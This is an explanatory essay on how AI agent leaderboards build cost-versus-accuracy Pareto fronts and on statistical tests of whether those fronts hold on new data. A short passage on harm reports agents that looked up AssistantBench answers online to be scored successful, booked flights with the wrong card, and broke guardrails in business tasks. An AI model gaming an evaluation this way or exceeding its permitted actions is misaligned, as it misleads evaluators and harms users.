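Developers can often raise accuracy just by spending more. AlphaCode, a system for programming contests, solved almost no problems without retries, over 15 per cent with 1,000 retries and over 30 per cent with a million. *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025; first released in 2024) cites this result and argues that accuracy alone cannot show whether an agent's design is good.

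They tested the point on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. Three published agents, LDB, LATS and Reflexion, run their code on example tests that come with each problem. After a failure they debug the code, explore alternatives or reflect on the mistake before trying again. Kapoor and colleagues compared them with three much simpler strategies:

- Retry calls the same model up to five times, stopping when the code passes the example tests.
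- Warming does the same but gradually raises the model's temperature, a setting that makes its answers more random.
- Escalation starts with a small, cheap model and moves to more expensive ones, ending with GPT-4, when the code fails.

They ran every agent five times. The warming strategy was not significantly less accurate than the best published agent. LDB and Reflexion cost over 50 per cent more than warming, and LATS cost over 50 times as much. Escalation strictly dominated the GPT-3.5 version of LDB, with higher accuracy at less than half the cost. None of the papers introducing the three agents reported cost as a main result.

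The models in this experiment are long out of date, and HumanEval suits retrying unusually well because its example tests reveal most failures at no cost. The cost-of-pass measure also assumes that detecting failures costs nothing. Kapoor and colleagues accept that planning and reflection may help on harder programming tasks. Their result still undermines any claim that a complicated agent is accurate because of its design, unless its developers have compared it with plain retrying at the same cost.

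They also tried to design agents that cost less to run. On HotPotQA, where an agent has to find several Wikipedia documents to answer a question, they searched for prompts that were both accurate and short. Compared with the standard settings of DSPy, a tool for optimising prompts, this reduced the running cost by 53 per cent with GPT-3.5 and 41 per cent with Llama-3-70B, at similar accuracy. A user would recover the cost of the search after about 1,350 questions. A front based on running costs alone leaves out such initial costs.

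### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, extended the comparison to nine benchmarks in web browsing, programming, scientific work and customer service. They tested nine models, three of them at two levels of reasoning effort, for 12 configurations in total. They also varied the scaffold, meaning the prompts, tools and control logic around the model. The study took 21,730 runs and cost about $40,000. They left Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 out of one web-browsing benchmark, Online Mind2Web, because they expected that testing it there would cost another $20,000, and ran the cheaper Claude Sonnet 4 instead.

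The most expensive run was on the front in only one of the nine benchmarks. The most expensive run can be on the front only if it is more accurate than all the others, so in the other eight benchmarks a cheaper run was at least as accurate. A higher reasoning effort setting also gave equal or lower accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons.

| Configuration | Benchmarks where it is on the front |
|---|---|
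| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 7 of 9 |
| GPT-5 (medium effort) | 4 of 9 |
| o4-mini (low effort) | 4 of 9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (high effort) | 1 of 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 1 of 8 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0 of 9 |

Much of Gemini 2.0 Flash's lead comes from its low price. Google charged $0.40 per million output tokens for it, while Anthropic charged $75 for Claude Opus 4.1. The cheapest system on a list is always on an ordinary front, so a model with such low prices would appear often even if it solved few tasks.

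On average, fewer than a third of the models were on the front, which is roughly what we would expect if the more expensive agents were no more accurate on average. When cost and accuracy are unrelated, the formula for random scores gives an average of about 3.1 of 12 configurations on an ordinary front, or 26 per cent.

The comparison is only rough because Kapoor and colleagues draw the convex hull instead of the ordinary front, reasoning that users can choose randomly between two agents. Their counts therefore leave out unsupported agents like S3 in the seven-system example. The counts also include the origin, which represents using no agent, at zero cost and zero accuracy.

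Adding the origin can exclude even the cheapest agent. Suppose we add an eighth agent that costs 50 cents per task and solves 20 per cent of tasks. No other agent dominates it, because all the others cost more. But a buyer could give half the tasks to S1 and skip the rest, which would also cost an average of 50 cents per task and would solve 35 per cent. The new agent lies below the hull, so this rule would exclude it. That is reasonable for a buyer who can skip tasks, but not for one who must attempt every task and has only 50 cents to spend on each.

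### Tokens, dollars and price cuts

When Kapoor and colleagues counted tokens instead of dollars, Claude Opus 4.1 was on the front in three of eight benchmarks rather than one. It could solve some tasks with few tokens, but each output token cost 7.5 times as much as one from GPT-5. Dollar costs matter to buyers, but *AI Agents That Matter* considers it reasonable to avoid them in scientific comparisons, because prices change over time and some developers are large enough to charge less. Token counts are more stable, but they aren't a neutral measure, since a token from a large model takes more computation than one from a small model.

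A price change can alter a Pareto front even if no system is retested. The study used prices from September 2025, after OpenAI had cut the price of o3 by 80 per cent. On AssistantBench, a test of web research, Princeton University's *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* site lists o3 with 38.8 per cent accuracy for $15.15 and GPT-5 with 35.2 per cent for $41.69, so o3 dominates GPT-5. At its original price, o3's run would have cost about $76. GPT-5 would then have been cheaper but less accurate, so neither would have dominated the other.

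The price of cached input, text the model has already processed, also matters for agents because they reread the same material at every step. When Anthropic cut this price for Claude Fable 5.1 from $1 to $0.25 per million tokens, the average cost of a task fell from $5.16 to $3.76, according to Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that benchmarks models. That saving of about $1.40 implies nearly 1.9 million cached tokens per task. A chart based only on the list prices for input and output would not show this saving.

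### The scaffold can matter as much as the model

Each point on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard represents a model together with a scaffold. Kapoor and colleagues compared specialised scaffolds with a general-purpose one on two benchmarks. The specialised scaffold was more accurate in 20 of 24 comparisons, and the general-purpose one was cheaper in 20 of 24, so in most cases neither dominated the other.

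The choice of scaffold can greatly affect both accuracy and cost on CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether agents can reproduce the results of published research. According to Princeton University's *CORE Agent* page, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42.2 per cent for $169 with the specialised scaffold, so that run is not on the front. With Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the same model scored 77.8 per cent for $87. Manual scoring, which fixed some grading errors, raised that score to 95.5 per cent, and the Princeton team declared the benchmark solved.

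The Claude Code run also strictly dominates the Claude Opus 4.1 run that scored 51.1 per cent for $412, which had been that model's only run on a dollar front. A leaderboard can therefore show what result an agent achieved and at what price, but a poor result may reflect the scaffold more than the model. Princeton University has since stopped adding new models in order to work on measuring reliability, so its fronts no longer describe the current market.

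### How two current leaderboards measure quality and cost

Artificial Analysis and Arena, a company whose users try out models on their own tasks, publish Pareto fronts that include recent models. The axes of the two companies' plots have similar names but measure different things.

| | Holistic Agent Leaderboard | Artificial Analysis | Agent Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | nine benchmarks, with a front for each | nine tests combined in one index | whatever users ask for |
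| Quality | share of tasks solved | weighted average of test scores | index based on user reactions and tool use |
| Cost | total for the benchmark | weighted average per task | median per task |

The current version of the Intelligence Index, which Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced in October, gives office work, coding, science and general knowledge a quarter of the weight each. The quality axis is therefore a weighted sum, and different weights could produce a different front. The choice of tests matters too. With the new version, the gap between the best model overall and the best open-weight model grew from 3 points to 12.

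Changing the tests also changes the measured cost. On 1 September 2026, Artificial Analysis gave Claude Fable 5.1 at maximum effort a score of 66 and a cost of $3.76 per task. Six days later, after two revisions of the index, it put the score at 53 and the cost at $7.63, probably because the new tests were harder and longer. Points from different versions of the index therefore should not be plotted on the same chart.

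Arena measures cost on real work. It divides each session into tasks, which may take several exchanges, and counts at most the first three tasks. Arena explains that later tasks cost more because the model has to process everything that came before, and that users have longer sessions with some models than with others. Without the limit, a model that people liked would look expensive. Arena also found that some models with low list prices cost more in practice because they took more steps or users needed more exchanges to get what they wanted.

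Even with the limit, models can face tasks of unequal difficulty. A user who is pleased with the first result may set a harder second task, which raises the measured cost of a good model. The mix of tasks may also differ from a buyer's own. Office work makes up 69 per cent of the tasks and coding 39 per cent, with some tasks in both categories.

### The fronts in late 2026

On 13 August 2026, Arena (2026) listed 49 models from about 1.8 million sessions, with nine on the front. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had the highest score, at $1.78 per task on its "High" effort setting. The "Max" setting cost $3.31 and scored slightly lower, so it was off the front. By 6 December, the list had grown to 76 models and the front to 13, and none of the nine from August was still on it. Arena (2026) gives the following figures, to which the last column adds whether the model lies on the convex hull:

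| Model and effort setting | Index | Cost per task | On the hull? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Max) | 1,432 | $11.57 | yes |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Max) | 1,359 | $8.11 | no |
| Gemini 4 Neon (xHigh) | 1,315 | $2.86 | yes |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (High) | 1,307 | $2.38 | yes |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (xHigh) | 1,264 | $1.64 | no |
| GPT-6.1 Sol (Max) | 1,238 | $1.08 | no |
| GPT-6.1 Terra (Max) | 1,231 | $1.04 | no |
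| MiniMax-M4 | 1,227 | $0.74 | yes |
| GPT-6.1 Sol (Medium) | 1,203 | $0.48 | yes |
| GPT-6.1 Terra (Medium) | 1,151 | $0.21 | no |
| Muse Ember 1.1 (Max) | 1,125 | $0.04 | yes |
| Muse Ember (Max) | 1,098 | $0.02 | yes |
| GPT-6 Luna (Low) | 1,014 | $0.01 | yes |

If Arena drew a convex hull, as the Holistic Agent Leaderboard does, five of the 13 models on its front would drop out, including GPT-6.1 Sol (Max), which Arena recommends as a "Daily Driver". The ordinary Pareto front seems the better choice for Arena. A user who splits tasks evenly between two agents can expect the average of their accuracies, but Arena's index is not a success rate, so an even mix of two models need not score halfway between them.

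Small changes in the data could change which models are on this front. GPT-6.1 Terra (Max) is on it because it is four cents cheaper than GPT-6.1 Sol (Max) and scores four index points higher than MiniMax-M4. Arena labels the scores of Gemini 4 Neon and Hydrogen as preliminary. Five more models are missing from the chart because too few of their sessions have a measured cost, and a cheap one could belong on the front.

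Measured costs also change between editions. On a front from the autumn, Arena put Claude Opus 5.5 (Max) at $6.17 and GPT-6.1 Sol (Max) at $0.75. By December these costs had risen by 31 and 44 per cent respectively. The increases may have come from Arena lengthening the period for the median from 14 days to 60, or from users setting longer tasks, rather than from higher list prices.

One expensive model can determine the nadir of such a front. In Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) of 22 November, Claude Fable 5.2 (Max) had the highest score and a median cost of $33.11 per task. Without it, the nadir cost would fall to $8.60, the cost of the next model on the front. The worst observed cost would still be at least $16.98, the cost of Claude Fable 5.1, which is dominated. If we rescaled costs so that the ideal was 0 and the nadir was 1, removing Claude Fable 5.2 would move Gemini 4 Neon, at $4.55,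 from 0.14 to 0.53.

According to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), most of the models on its cost front on 17 November were OpenAI's, and the rest came from Anthropic and Meta. On the front that used output tokens instead of dollars, Meta had no models, and Claude Fable 5.2 was the only one from outside OpenAI. Google had no model on either front, though Gemini 4 Neon came out a day later. By contrast, Google had three models on Arena's December front.

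The two leaderboards differ most clearly on OpenAI's newest models. Artificial Analysis ranked GPT-6.2 Astra second overall. On Arena's overall index, however, the older GPT-6.1 Sol (Max) strictly dominated it, scoring 1,238 at $1.08 per task against 1,228 at $4.25. The type of task explains part of this difference. On Arena's coding index, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 72 points higher than GPT-6.1 Sol, but Gemini 4 Neon was better and cheaper, so GPT-6.2 Astra was still off the front.

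Leaderboards can even differ on which of two models costs less. Artificial Analysis found that Gemini 4 Neon cost about 17 per cent less per task than Gemini 4 Carbon, while on Arena it cost 20 per cent more. The effort settings may not match, and Arena's users may give the two models different work. Neither leaderboard can separate these causes. Buyers have more reason to follow Artificial Analysis if their tasks resemble fixed tests, and Arena if they work with an agent interactively.

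Rounded scores can hide why a model is on the front. In September, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 both scored 53 at maximum effort, for $3.26 and $7.63 per task. GPT-6 Astra dominates on these figures, yet Artificial Analysis placed both models on the front, which is possible only if Claude Fable 5.1's unrounded score was higher, by less than a point. A buyer would pay $4.37 more per task for that fraction of a point. The next section considers whether differences this small are real.

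New releases then made the September front obsolete. After a week, OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Sol with GPT-6.1 Sol, which scored within a point of GPT-6 Astra at $0.72 per task, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026). In November, GPT-6.2 Sol matched GPT-6 Astra's score at about 15 per cent of its cost. A published front is therefore a poor basis for a long contract with one supplier.

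### Criteria missing from the charts

Speed is the easiest missing criterion to add. Kapoor and colleagues left it out because they ran hundreds of agents in parallel, which can cause delays that ordinary users would not see. Arena lists times but draws its front from cost and quality alone. Claude Opus 5.5 (High) is off that front because Gemini 4 Carbon scores 27 points higher and costs six cents less. But Claude Opus 5.5 (High) takes 5 minutes per task, compared with 12 for Gemini 4 Carbon. If time were a third criterion, Claude Opus 5.5 (High), Gemini 4 Argon (High) and GPT-6.2 Sol (Max) would all join the front.

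Harm is harder to measure. Kapoor and colleagues point out that web benchmarks give a zero both to an agent that declines to answer and to one that leaks a user's credit card details. When they used language models to search the agents' logs, they found agents that had booked flights with the wrong card. They also found eight cases on AssistantBench where an agent was scored as successful after looking up the benchmark's answers online.

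A rare but serious failure can outweigh the difference in price between two agents. Suppose two agents solve the same share of tasks, but one costs a dollar less per task and leaks card details once in every 100 tasks. If each leak does $500 of damage, leaks add an average of $5 per task, so the agent that dominates on the chart actually costs $4 more per task.

Accuracy can also penalise caution. Agents on AssistantBench are instructed not to guess, and Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes withheld a correct answer because its confidence was too low. The benchmark counted this as a failure, although some users would prefer a cautious agent.

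The Artificial Analysis index penalises some harmful behaviour. In AutomationBench-AA, a set of 657 business tasks, an agent that breaks any guardrail scores zero for that task, however much of the work it completed. GPT-6 Astra averaged 68.5 per cent, but it met every objective without a violation in only 41.6 per cent of the tasks. The test makes up 5 per cent of the index, so breaking a guardrail in every task would have lowered GPT-6 Astra's index score by only about 3.4 points.

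## Tests of whether a measured front holds on new data

On the September leaderboard, Claude Fable 5.1 was on the front only because of a lead of less than one index point, which another batch of test tasks might have erased. An empirical front is computed as if every measured score were exact, so a reader can't tell which of its members would stay on it in a second test.

### Why an empirical front flatters its members

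Picking the best of several noisy scores favours systems that scored well by luck. Suppose ten systems have different prices but the same true error rate of 12 per cent. The true front contains only the cheapest. We test each system on its own random sample of 500 tasks and keep those with a lower measured error than every cheaper system. Ignoring ties, the kth cheapest system has a probability of 1/k of being kept, so the measured front contains on average 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/10, or about 2.9, systems. The lowest measured error is on average 9.8 per cent, so a reader would wrongly conclude that paying more improves accuracy by about two percentage points.

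*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for this effect. If K candidates differ in quality and the measurements are noisy, the measured gain of the best-looking candidate exceeds its true gain by an average of

(1 − h²) σ κ,

provided that nobody has already used the test data for an earlier selection. Here σ is the standard deviation of the measured scores, h² is the share of their variance that comes from real differences, and κ is the expected maximum of K draws from a standard normal distribution. For ten candidates κ is 1.54. In the example h² is zero and σ is 1.45 points, so the overstatement is 2.2 points. *Valuing Winners* (2026) finds the bias largest with small samples, noisy measurements and near-ties. It also warns that aggressive corrections can overshoot and make the winner look worse than it is.

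The bias is greatest at the expensive end of a front. The cheapest system is on the front whatever its score, so its measured error is right on average. A more expensive system is included only if it scores better than every cheaper one, and lucky measurements make that more likely. *Quantum Control Experiments as a Testbed for Evolutionary Multi-Objective Algorithms* (2011) shows this effect in a simulated physics experiment. Measuring a design from the front 100 times gave a spread of scores, and the front consisted of the best outliers from such spreads.

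More data shrinks the leads that systems gain by chance, but it doesn't stop chance from putting systems on the front. With 50,000 tasks per system, the ten equal systems would still give a front of about 2.9 members, although the apparent gain would fall to 0.2 points. Súkeník and Lampert (2022) prove in *Generalization in Multi-objective machine learning* that every truly Pareto-optimal solution has an empirically optimal one close to it, but that some empirically optimal solutions are not close to any truly optimal one. Chance can also push a system off the front when it belongs there, and a single task is enough to do this when two systems are nearly level.

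### Scoring the front on held-out data

Researchers can test a front by choosing its points on one set of data and scoring them on another. In simulations, they can also look up the noiseless scores of the chosen points, as *Parallel Bayesian Optimization of Multiple Noisy Objectives with Expected Hypervolume Improvement* (2021) does, but with real data those scores are unknown.

Feurer, Eggensperger and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, worked out how a held-out test applies to a whole front, and could find no earlier study of the problem. They consider tuning, where a search tries many settings of a model, scores them on validation data and returns the non-dominated ones. On fresh test data, some of the returned models may dominate others. Dropping the dominated models and computing the hypervolume of the rest overstates the result, because a developer has to pick a model before seeing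 the test scores and may pick one of those dropped. It also rewards a search for returning as many models as possible and leaving the selection to the test set.

Feurer and colleagues instead compute two fronts, both from the models that the validation data selected:

- The optimistic front contains the selected models that no other selected model dominates on the test data.
- The pessimistic front contains the selected models that dominate no other selected model on the test data.

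The approximation gap is the hypervolume of the optimistic front minus that of the pessimistic one. Suppose we retest the five systems on the earlier example front, with these invented results:

| System | Cost | Error, first test | Error, new test | Optimistic front | Pessimistic front |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | 1 | 30 | 31 | yes | yes |
| S2 | 2 | 20 | 19 | yes | no, dominates S3 |
| S3 | 4 | 16 | 20 | no | yes |
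| S4 | 5 | 12 | 12 | yes | no, dominates S5 |
| S5 | 12 | 10 | 13 | no | yes |

With the reference point at (13.1, 32), the front had a hypervolume of 206.2 on the first test. On the new test, the optimistic front has a hypervolume of 202 and the pessimistic front 119.9, a gap of 82.1. A buyer who chooses well from the original front loses almost nothing, but one who chooses S3 or S5 pays more for a less accurate system.

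The gap measures changes in which systems dominate others. If every system's error rose by five points on the new test, none would dominate another and the gap would be zero. Detecting such a shared decline also requires comparing the validation hypervolume with the test values.

Feurer and colleagues tried the method on a data set of 1,000 German credit applicants, using 600 for training, 200 for validation and 200 for testing. They used random search to tune a random forest and a linear classifier for precision (the share of flagged cases that are truly positive) and recall (the share of positive cases that the model flags). The test columns give the range from the pessimistic to the optimistic hypervolume.

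| Search steps | Forest, validation | Forest, test | Linear, validation | Linear, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.566 | 0.565 to 0.583 | 0.580 | 0.597 to 0.599 |
| 100 | 0.636 | 0.597 to 0.613 | 0.594 | 0.563 to 0.580 |
| 200 | 0.643 | 0.606 to 0.627 | 0.633 | 0.586 to 0.599 |
| 500 | 0.656 | 0.572 to 0.638 | 0.634 | 0.564 to 0.592 |

After 500 steps, the forest's validation hypervolume was 0.656, above the whole range of its test values. Between 200 and 500 steps, the validation hypervolume rose while the pessimistic test value fell from 0.606 to 0.572, so some late additions to the front were bad choices. This bias is only a tendency, since the linear classifier did better on the test data than on the validation data after 50 steps.

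Feurer and colleagues count one method as better than another if its pessimistic hypervolume exceeds the other's optimistic hypervolume. By this rule, the linear classifier is better at 50 steps, the forest is better at 200, and neither is better at 500. They write that no statement is possible at 100 steps, but by their figures the forest is better, 0.597 to 0.580. That margin is wider than the one at 200 steps, where they declare the forest better. Either the text or the table probably contains an error.

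The experiment proves that the problem exists but gives little evidence of how large it usually is. Feurer and colleagues picked this data set partly because it is small enough to make scores vary a lot. The test set has about 60 positive cases, so one case changes recall by about 1.7 percentage points. The two fronts are not confidence limits, because both come from the same 200 applicants and another 200 would give different values.

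### Testing each step along a leaderboard's front

Leaderboards rarely have a second set of tasks, but they often have every system's result on every task. In *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks*, Srinivasan and Menzies (2026) extracted 58,197 such results from the public traces of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard and kept seven benchmarks with complete data, covering 262 runs. They recalculated each run's cost from its token counts at a single set of prices and drew the ordinary Pareto front, whereas the leaderboard draws a convex hull. They then tested whether the gain in accuracy from each member of the front to the next more expensive one could be due to chance.

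The exact McNemar test uses only the tasks on which two runs disagree. If the runs were equally good, each disagreement would be as likely to favour one as the other. If all m disagreements favour the same run, the p-value is 2 × (1/2)^m, which is 0.063 for five disagreements and 0.031 for six. A significant difference at the usual 5 per cent level therefore requires at least six disagreements.

Srinivasan and Menzies compared 5,371 pairs of runs, so chance alone could produce up to about 270 apparent differences without a correction. They used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which sorts the N p-values for each benchmark, finds the largest k for which the kth smallest is at most 0.05k/N, and accepts the differences with the k smallest p-values. This is meant to keep false findings to about 5 per cent of those accepted. They call every other pair unresolved.

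| Benchmark | Tasks | Runs | Unresolved steps on the front | Unresolved pairs | True gap needed for an 80% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified Mini (software repair) | 48 | 34 | 3 of 4 | 40.1% | 20.7 points |
| USACO (programming contests) | 307 | 15 | 0 of 4 | 21.9% | 6.6 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 65 | 38 | 2 of 2 | 100% | 12.2 |
| CORE-Bench (reproducing research) | 45 | 61 | 7 of 8 | 67.5% | 24.9 |
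| GAIA (general assistance) | 165 | 35 | 7 of 9 | 32.4% | 13.3 |
| TAU-bench Airline (customer service) | 50 | 47 | 6 of 6 | 79.8% | 30.2 |
| AssistantBench (web research) | 33 | 32 | 2 of 2 | 100% | 22.8 |

Of the 35 steps, 27 are unresolved. The figures in the last column are not corrected for multiple comparisons, so the gaps needed in practice are larger than those shown.

Part of the 27 comes from comparing neighbours. When a benchmark has more runs, the members of its front tend to lie closer together, which makes each step harder to resolve. Several unresolved steps can still add up to a clear difference between the two ends. On SWE-bench, three of the four steps are unresolved, but about 60 per cent of all pairs are resolved. The result therefore casts more doubt on fine distinctions along the front than on its general shape.

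### Why 48 tasks cannot settle a 14.6-point gap

The most accurate SWE-bench run cost $170.78. A run that cost $34.16, a fifth as much, was 14.6 percentage points less accurate. This difference is unresolved because it amounts to only seven of the 48 tasks.

The uncorrected test needs at least six one-sided disagreements, so no gap below 6/48, or 12.5 points, can pass. Six are not enough after the correction, because 336 of the 561 SWE-bench pairs were resolved, which put the p-value cut-off at about 0.030, and six disagreements give 0.031. A lead of seven tasks would pass only if the cheaper run had solved nothing that the leader missed. But it must have solved at least one such task, and even an eight-to-one split gives a p-value of 0.039, while a ten-to-three split gives 0.09. On AssistantBench, even the uncorrected minimum of 18.2 points exceeds the whole range of observed scores, so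 no pair of runs could have passed.

To save money, the leaderboard used a sample of 50 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The smallest detectable gap is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tasks, so using all 500 would lower it from 20.7 points to about six. It would also raise the cost of testing the 34 runs from about $5,400 to about $56,000.

Failing to resolve a difference between two runs doesn't show that they are equal, just as failing to reject a hypothesis in the permutation test for stochastic dominance doesn't prove it. To support a claim that two runs are practically equal, one can check whether a 90 per cent interval for their difference lies entirely within some tolerance. With a tolerance of 10 points either way, only 4.8 per cent of the SWE-bench pairs qualify. On TAU-bench Airline, 79.8 per cent of pairs are unresolved but only 0.2 per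 cent qualify. On SciCode, 75.7 per cent qualify, because all its runs score within about nine points of each other.

A buyer may still reasonably choose the more expensive run when the difference is unresolved. The leader cost $136.62 more and solved seven more tasks, or about $20 for each extra task. If the true gap were half as large, each would cost about $39. A company whose engineers would need an hour to fix each remaining fault might reasonably pay either amount. However, the leader's score is the highest of 34, so selection has probably inflated its lead. Srinivasan and Menzies conclude that the cheaper run deserves further testing before a team commits to the expensive one.

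### Errors in cost

Sampling noise mainly affects accuracy, but the cost figures can also be wrong. Across the 333 runs with usable figures, the published cost typically matched the reconstructed cost closely and was no higher in half of them, but in about one run in twenty it was at least five times as high. In the worst case it was 11.7 times as high, at $489.29 for tokens that should have cost $41.76, apparently because the logs counted cached text twice. The costs of sixteen o3 runs were recorded at the model's old, higher prices. Such errors can take a run off the front, and no statistical test on the tasks would detect them.

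The reconstruction relies on assumptions, especially about cached tokens, so its figures are better for comparing runs than for predicting a bill. Testing on selected tasks can also bias cost estimates. An attempt cost $4.38 on average for SWE-bench tasks that fewer than 30 per cent of runs solved, compared with $2.59 for tasks of medium difficulty. Using only medium tasks, which are best for telling agents apart, would therefore understate the cost of the whole benchmark by about 20 per cent.

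Srinivasan and Menzies also looked for cheaper ways to choose an agent. Successive halving gives every candidate a small testing budget, drops the less accurate half and repeats with the survivors. On SWE-bench, it took $353.62, or 6.6 per cent of the cost of testing everything, to choose an acceptable agent 80 per cent of the time. An agent was acceptable if it was affordable and not resolvably worse than the best affordable one. This standard is lenient, since every affordable agent on SciCode meets it. The calculation also assumes that the tester knows each task's cost in advance. Under that assumption, successive halving was cheapest or tied for cheapest on all seven benchmarks, but without it the method was cheapest on four.

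All these tests are limited by the possibility that tasks from the same software project are not independent. They are also limited because the leaderboard ran only four configurations more than once, so little is known about how much an agent's score varies between runs.

### Resampling the whole front

Pairwise tests don't give the chance that a system belongs on the front, which depends on all its rivals at once. The paired bootstrap estimates this by imitating a repeat of the whole evaluation:

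1. Draw as many tasks as the original test had, at random and with replacement, so that some tasks appear several times and others not at all.
2. Recompute every system's cost and error on this same draw.
3. Find the non-dominated systems.
4. Repeat many times, usually 10,000, and record how often each system is on the front.

The method is paired because it uses the same draw of tasks for every system, which largely cancels out the effect of drawing easy or hard tasks.

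Suppose S4 and S5 took the same 500 tasks and disagreed on 50, with S5 right on 30 of them and S4 on 20. S5 leads by ten tasks, and the standard deviation of that lead across resamples is about seven. S5 stays ahead, and therefore on the front, in about 91 per cent of the resamples. The McNemar test on the same data gives a p-value of 0.20, so it remains unclear which system is more accurate. A 91 per cent probability of being on the front is therefore weaker evidence than it sounds. When a system's place depends on beating one rival, the probability has to reach about 97.5 per cent to match the usual standard of significance. For the cheapest system, the probability is close to 100 per cent however inaccurate it is, provided it costs much less than the others.

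Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?*, applied the bootstrap to methods that shorten a language model's written reasoning. Their fronts trade the length of the reasoning against a measure of trustworthiness. These are the results for Qwen3-8B, a small open model:

| Benchmark | Same front in | Original members and how often they stayed |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench (refusing harmful requests) | 30.8% of resamples | uncompressed model 91.2%, TokenSkip 99.8% |
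| AgentHarm (avoiding harmful multi-step tasks) | 67.8% | BeConcise 77.7%, TokenSkip 100% |
| MMLU-ProX (questions in 29 languages) | 76.6% | BeConcise 84.7%, L1-Exact 91.7%, L1-Max 100% |
| FaithEval (recognising unanswerable questions) | 95.3% | L1-Exact 97.5%, L1-Max 100% |

On HarmBench, the exact front reappeared in fewer than a third of the resamples. The two percentages in the last column imply that both original members stayed in at least 91 per cent of resamples, so in at least 60 per cent the front kept them and gained at least one other method. Two methods narrowly missed the original front, which a list of probabilities for the original members alone does not show. One, trained on a preference for short, good answers, responded safely to 65.0 per cent of the 400 requests, one request fewer than TokenSkip (65.3 per cent), which also used fewer tokens. The other, L1-Max, averaged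 505 tokens to TokenSkip's 500. It joins the front as the shortest method in any resample where its average falls below TokenSkip's, even though its safety score is seven points lower.

The 176 tasks in AgentHarm are 44 harmful requests, each in four versions. Versions of one request probably succeed or fail together, so sampling them separately would make the front look more stable than it is.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ROM*, avoid this by resampling whole problems, keeping all the answers to each problem together. Their method reads a model's internal states while it reasons and stops it once further reasoning seems redundant. They compared the method with ordinary decoding and up to nine other stopping methods on each of five models and five benchmarks, giving 25 settings. The method was on the measured front of accuracy and length in all 25. Across 20,000 resamples per setting,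 its membership probability ranged from 0.94 to 1.00 and averaged 0.992.

These high values can arise without a reliable gain in accuracy, because having the shortest output is enough to put the method on the front, and it did so in 16 settings. For accuracy, Wang and colleagues also report paired differences from ordinary decoding, corrected for the 25 comparisons. Accuracy was significantly higher in 14 settings and significantly lower in none, while output was significantly shorter in all 25. The reduction in length is therefore better established than the gain in accuracy. On AIME25, a set of 30 competition problems, Qwen3-8B scored 27.3 per cent with the method and 27.0 without it, a difference of one answer in 300.

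### What resampling leaves out

When the points on a front are not named systems, membership probabilities are less useful, but one can put an error band around the curve instead. In *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, Guan, Li and colleagues (2026) computed the best accuracy that ideal stopping rules could reach at each token budget. They used 963 questions, six models and 16 reasoning traces per question and model. In each of 10,000 resamples, they drew questions, then traces within each question, and re-solved the optimisation. The 95 per cent intervals apply to each budget separately, so the chance that the true curve leaves the band somewhere is higher than 5 per cent.

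Their data also show selection bias directly. To find the best place to stop a trace, they cut it at many points, generated 16 answers from each and took the point with the highest share of correct answers. With 16 answers per point, reasoning to the end appeared to lower accuracy by 9.03 percentage points compared with stopping at the best point. When they used only four of the 16, the apparent loss was 11.07 points. The models and traces were the same, but the scores were noisier, so luck had more influence on which point looked best. The estimate was still falling at 16 answers, so the true loss is probably smaller than nine points. The bootstrap keeps these answers fixed, so its intervals do not account for this bias.

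Membership probabilities have the same weakness. If S5 were really no more accurate than S4 and its ten-task lead were due to luck, the resamples would still centre on a ten-task lead and put S5 on the front 91 per cent of the time. Only new data can reveal that kind of luck, so a held-out test remains valuable even for a bootstrapped front.

Resampling test items also does not account for random variation between training runs. *VampPrior Unleashed* (2026) instead resamples 20 training runs of each configuration and recomputes everything that depends on them, including the bounds used to rescale the criteria. The choice of benchmarks also adds uncertainty. In *A Scaled-Up Empirical Study of Syntactic Language Models* (2026), one model had the best average in 52 per cent of resamples. Leaving out a single benchmark of yes-or-no questions reduced its share to 27 per cent, and another model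 led with 67 per cent.

### What to report with a front

A paper can at least state how it decided which systems are on the front. *ProbabilityBench* (2026) states that its front is based on averages over three runs and does not claim that the differences are significant. A fuller report would give the probability that each tested system is on the front, including those just off the measured front, and say whether the resampling covered tasks, training runs or both.

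A report should also give the paired difference between neighbouring systems on the front, with an interval. In the example, S5 leads S4 by 2 points, with a 90 per cent interval from −0.3 to 4.3. The interval is more informative than a p-value of 0.20 because it shows that the systems are probably within five points of each other but may differ by four.

The last item is a margin, preferably chosen before seeing the scores, below which the evaluator ignores a difference. With a margin of 2.5 points, we can go through the systems from cheapest to most expensive and keep one only if its error is more than 2.5 points below that of the last system kept. This keeps S1 to S4 and drops S5. Each system has to be compared with the last one kept, not the one just before it, because small differences add up. If four systems had errors of 30, 28, 26 and 24 per cent, comparing each with the one before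 it would remove all but the first, although the last is six points better.

The right margin depends on what an error costs. A buyer who loses $100 per error can reject S5 without another test, because even the top of the interval, 4.3 points, is worth $4.30 per task, less than the extra $7 that S5 costs. If an error costs $1,000, the same interval runs from a loss of $3 to a gain of $43 per task before S5's extra cost, and it is worth paying for more test tasks before choosing.
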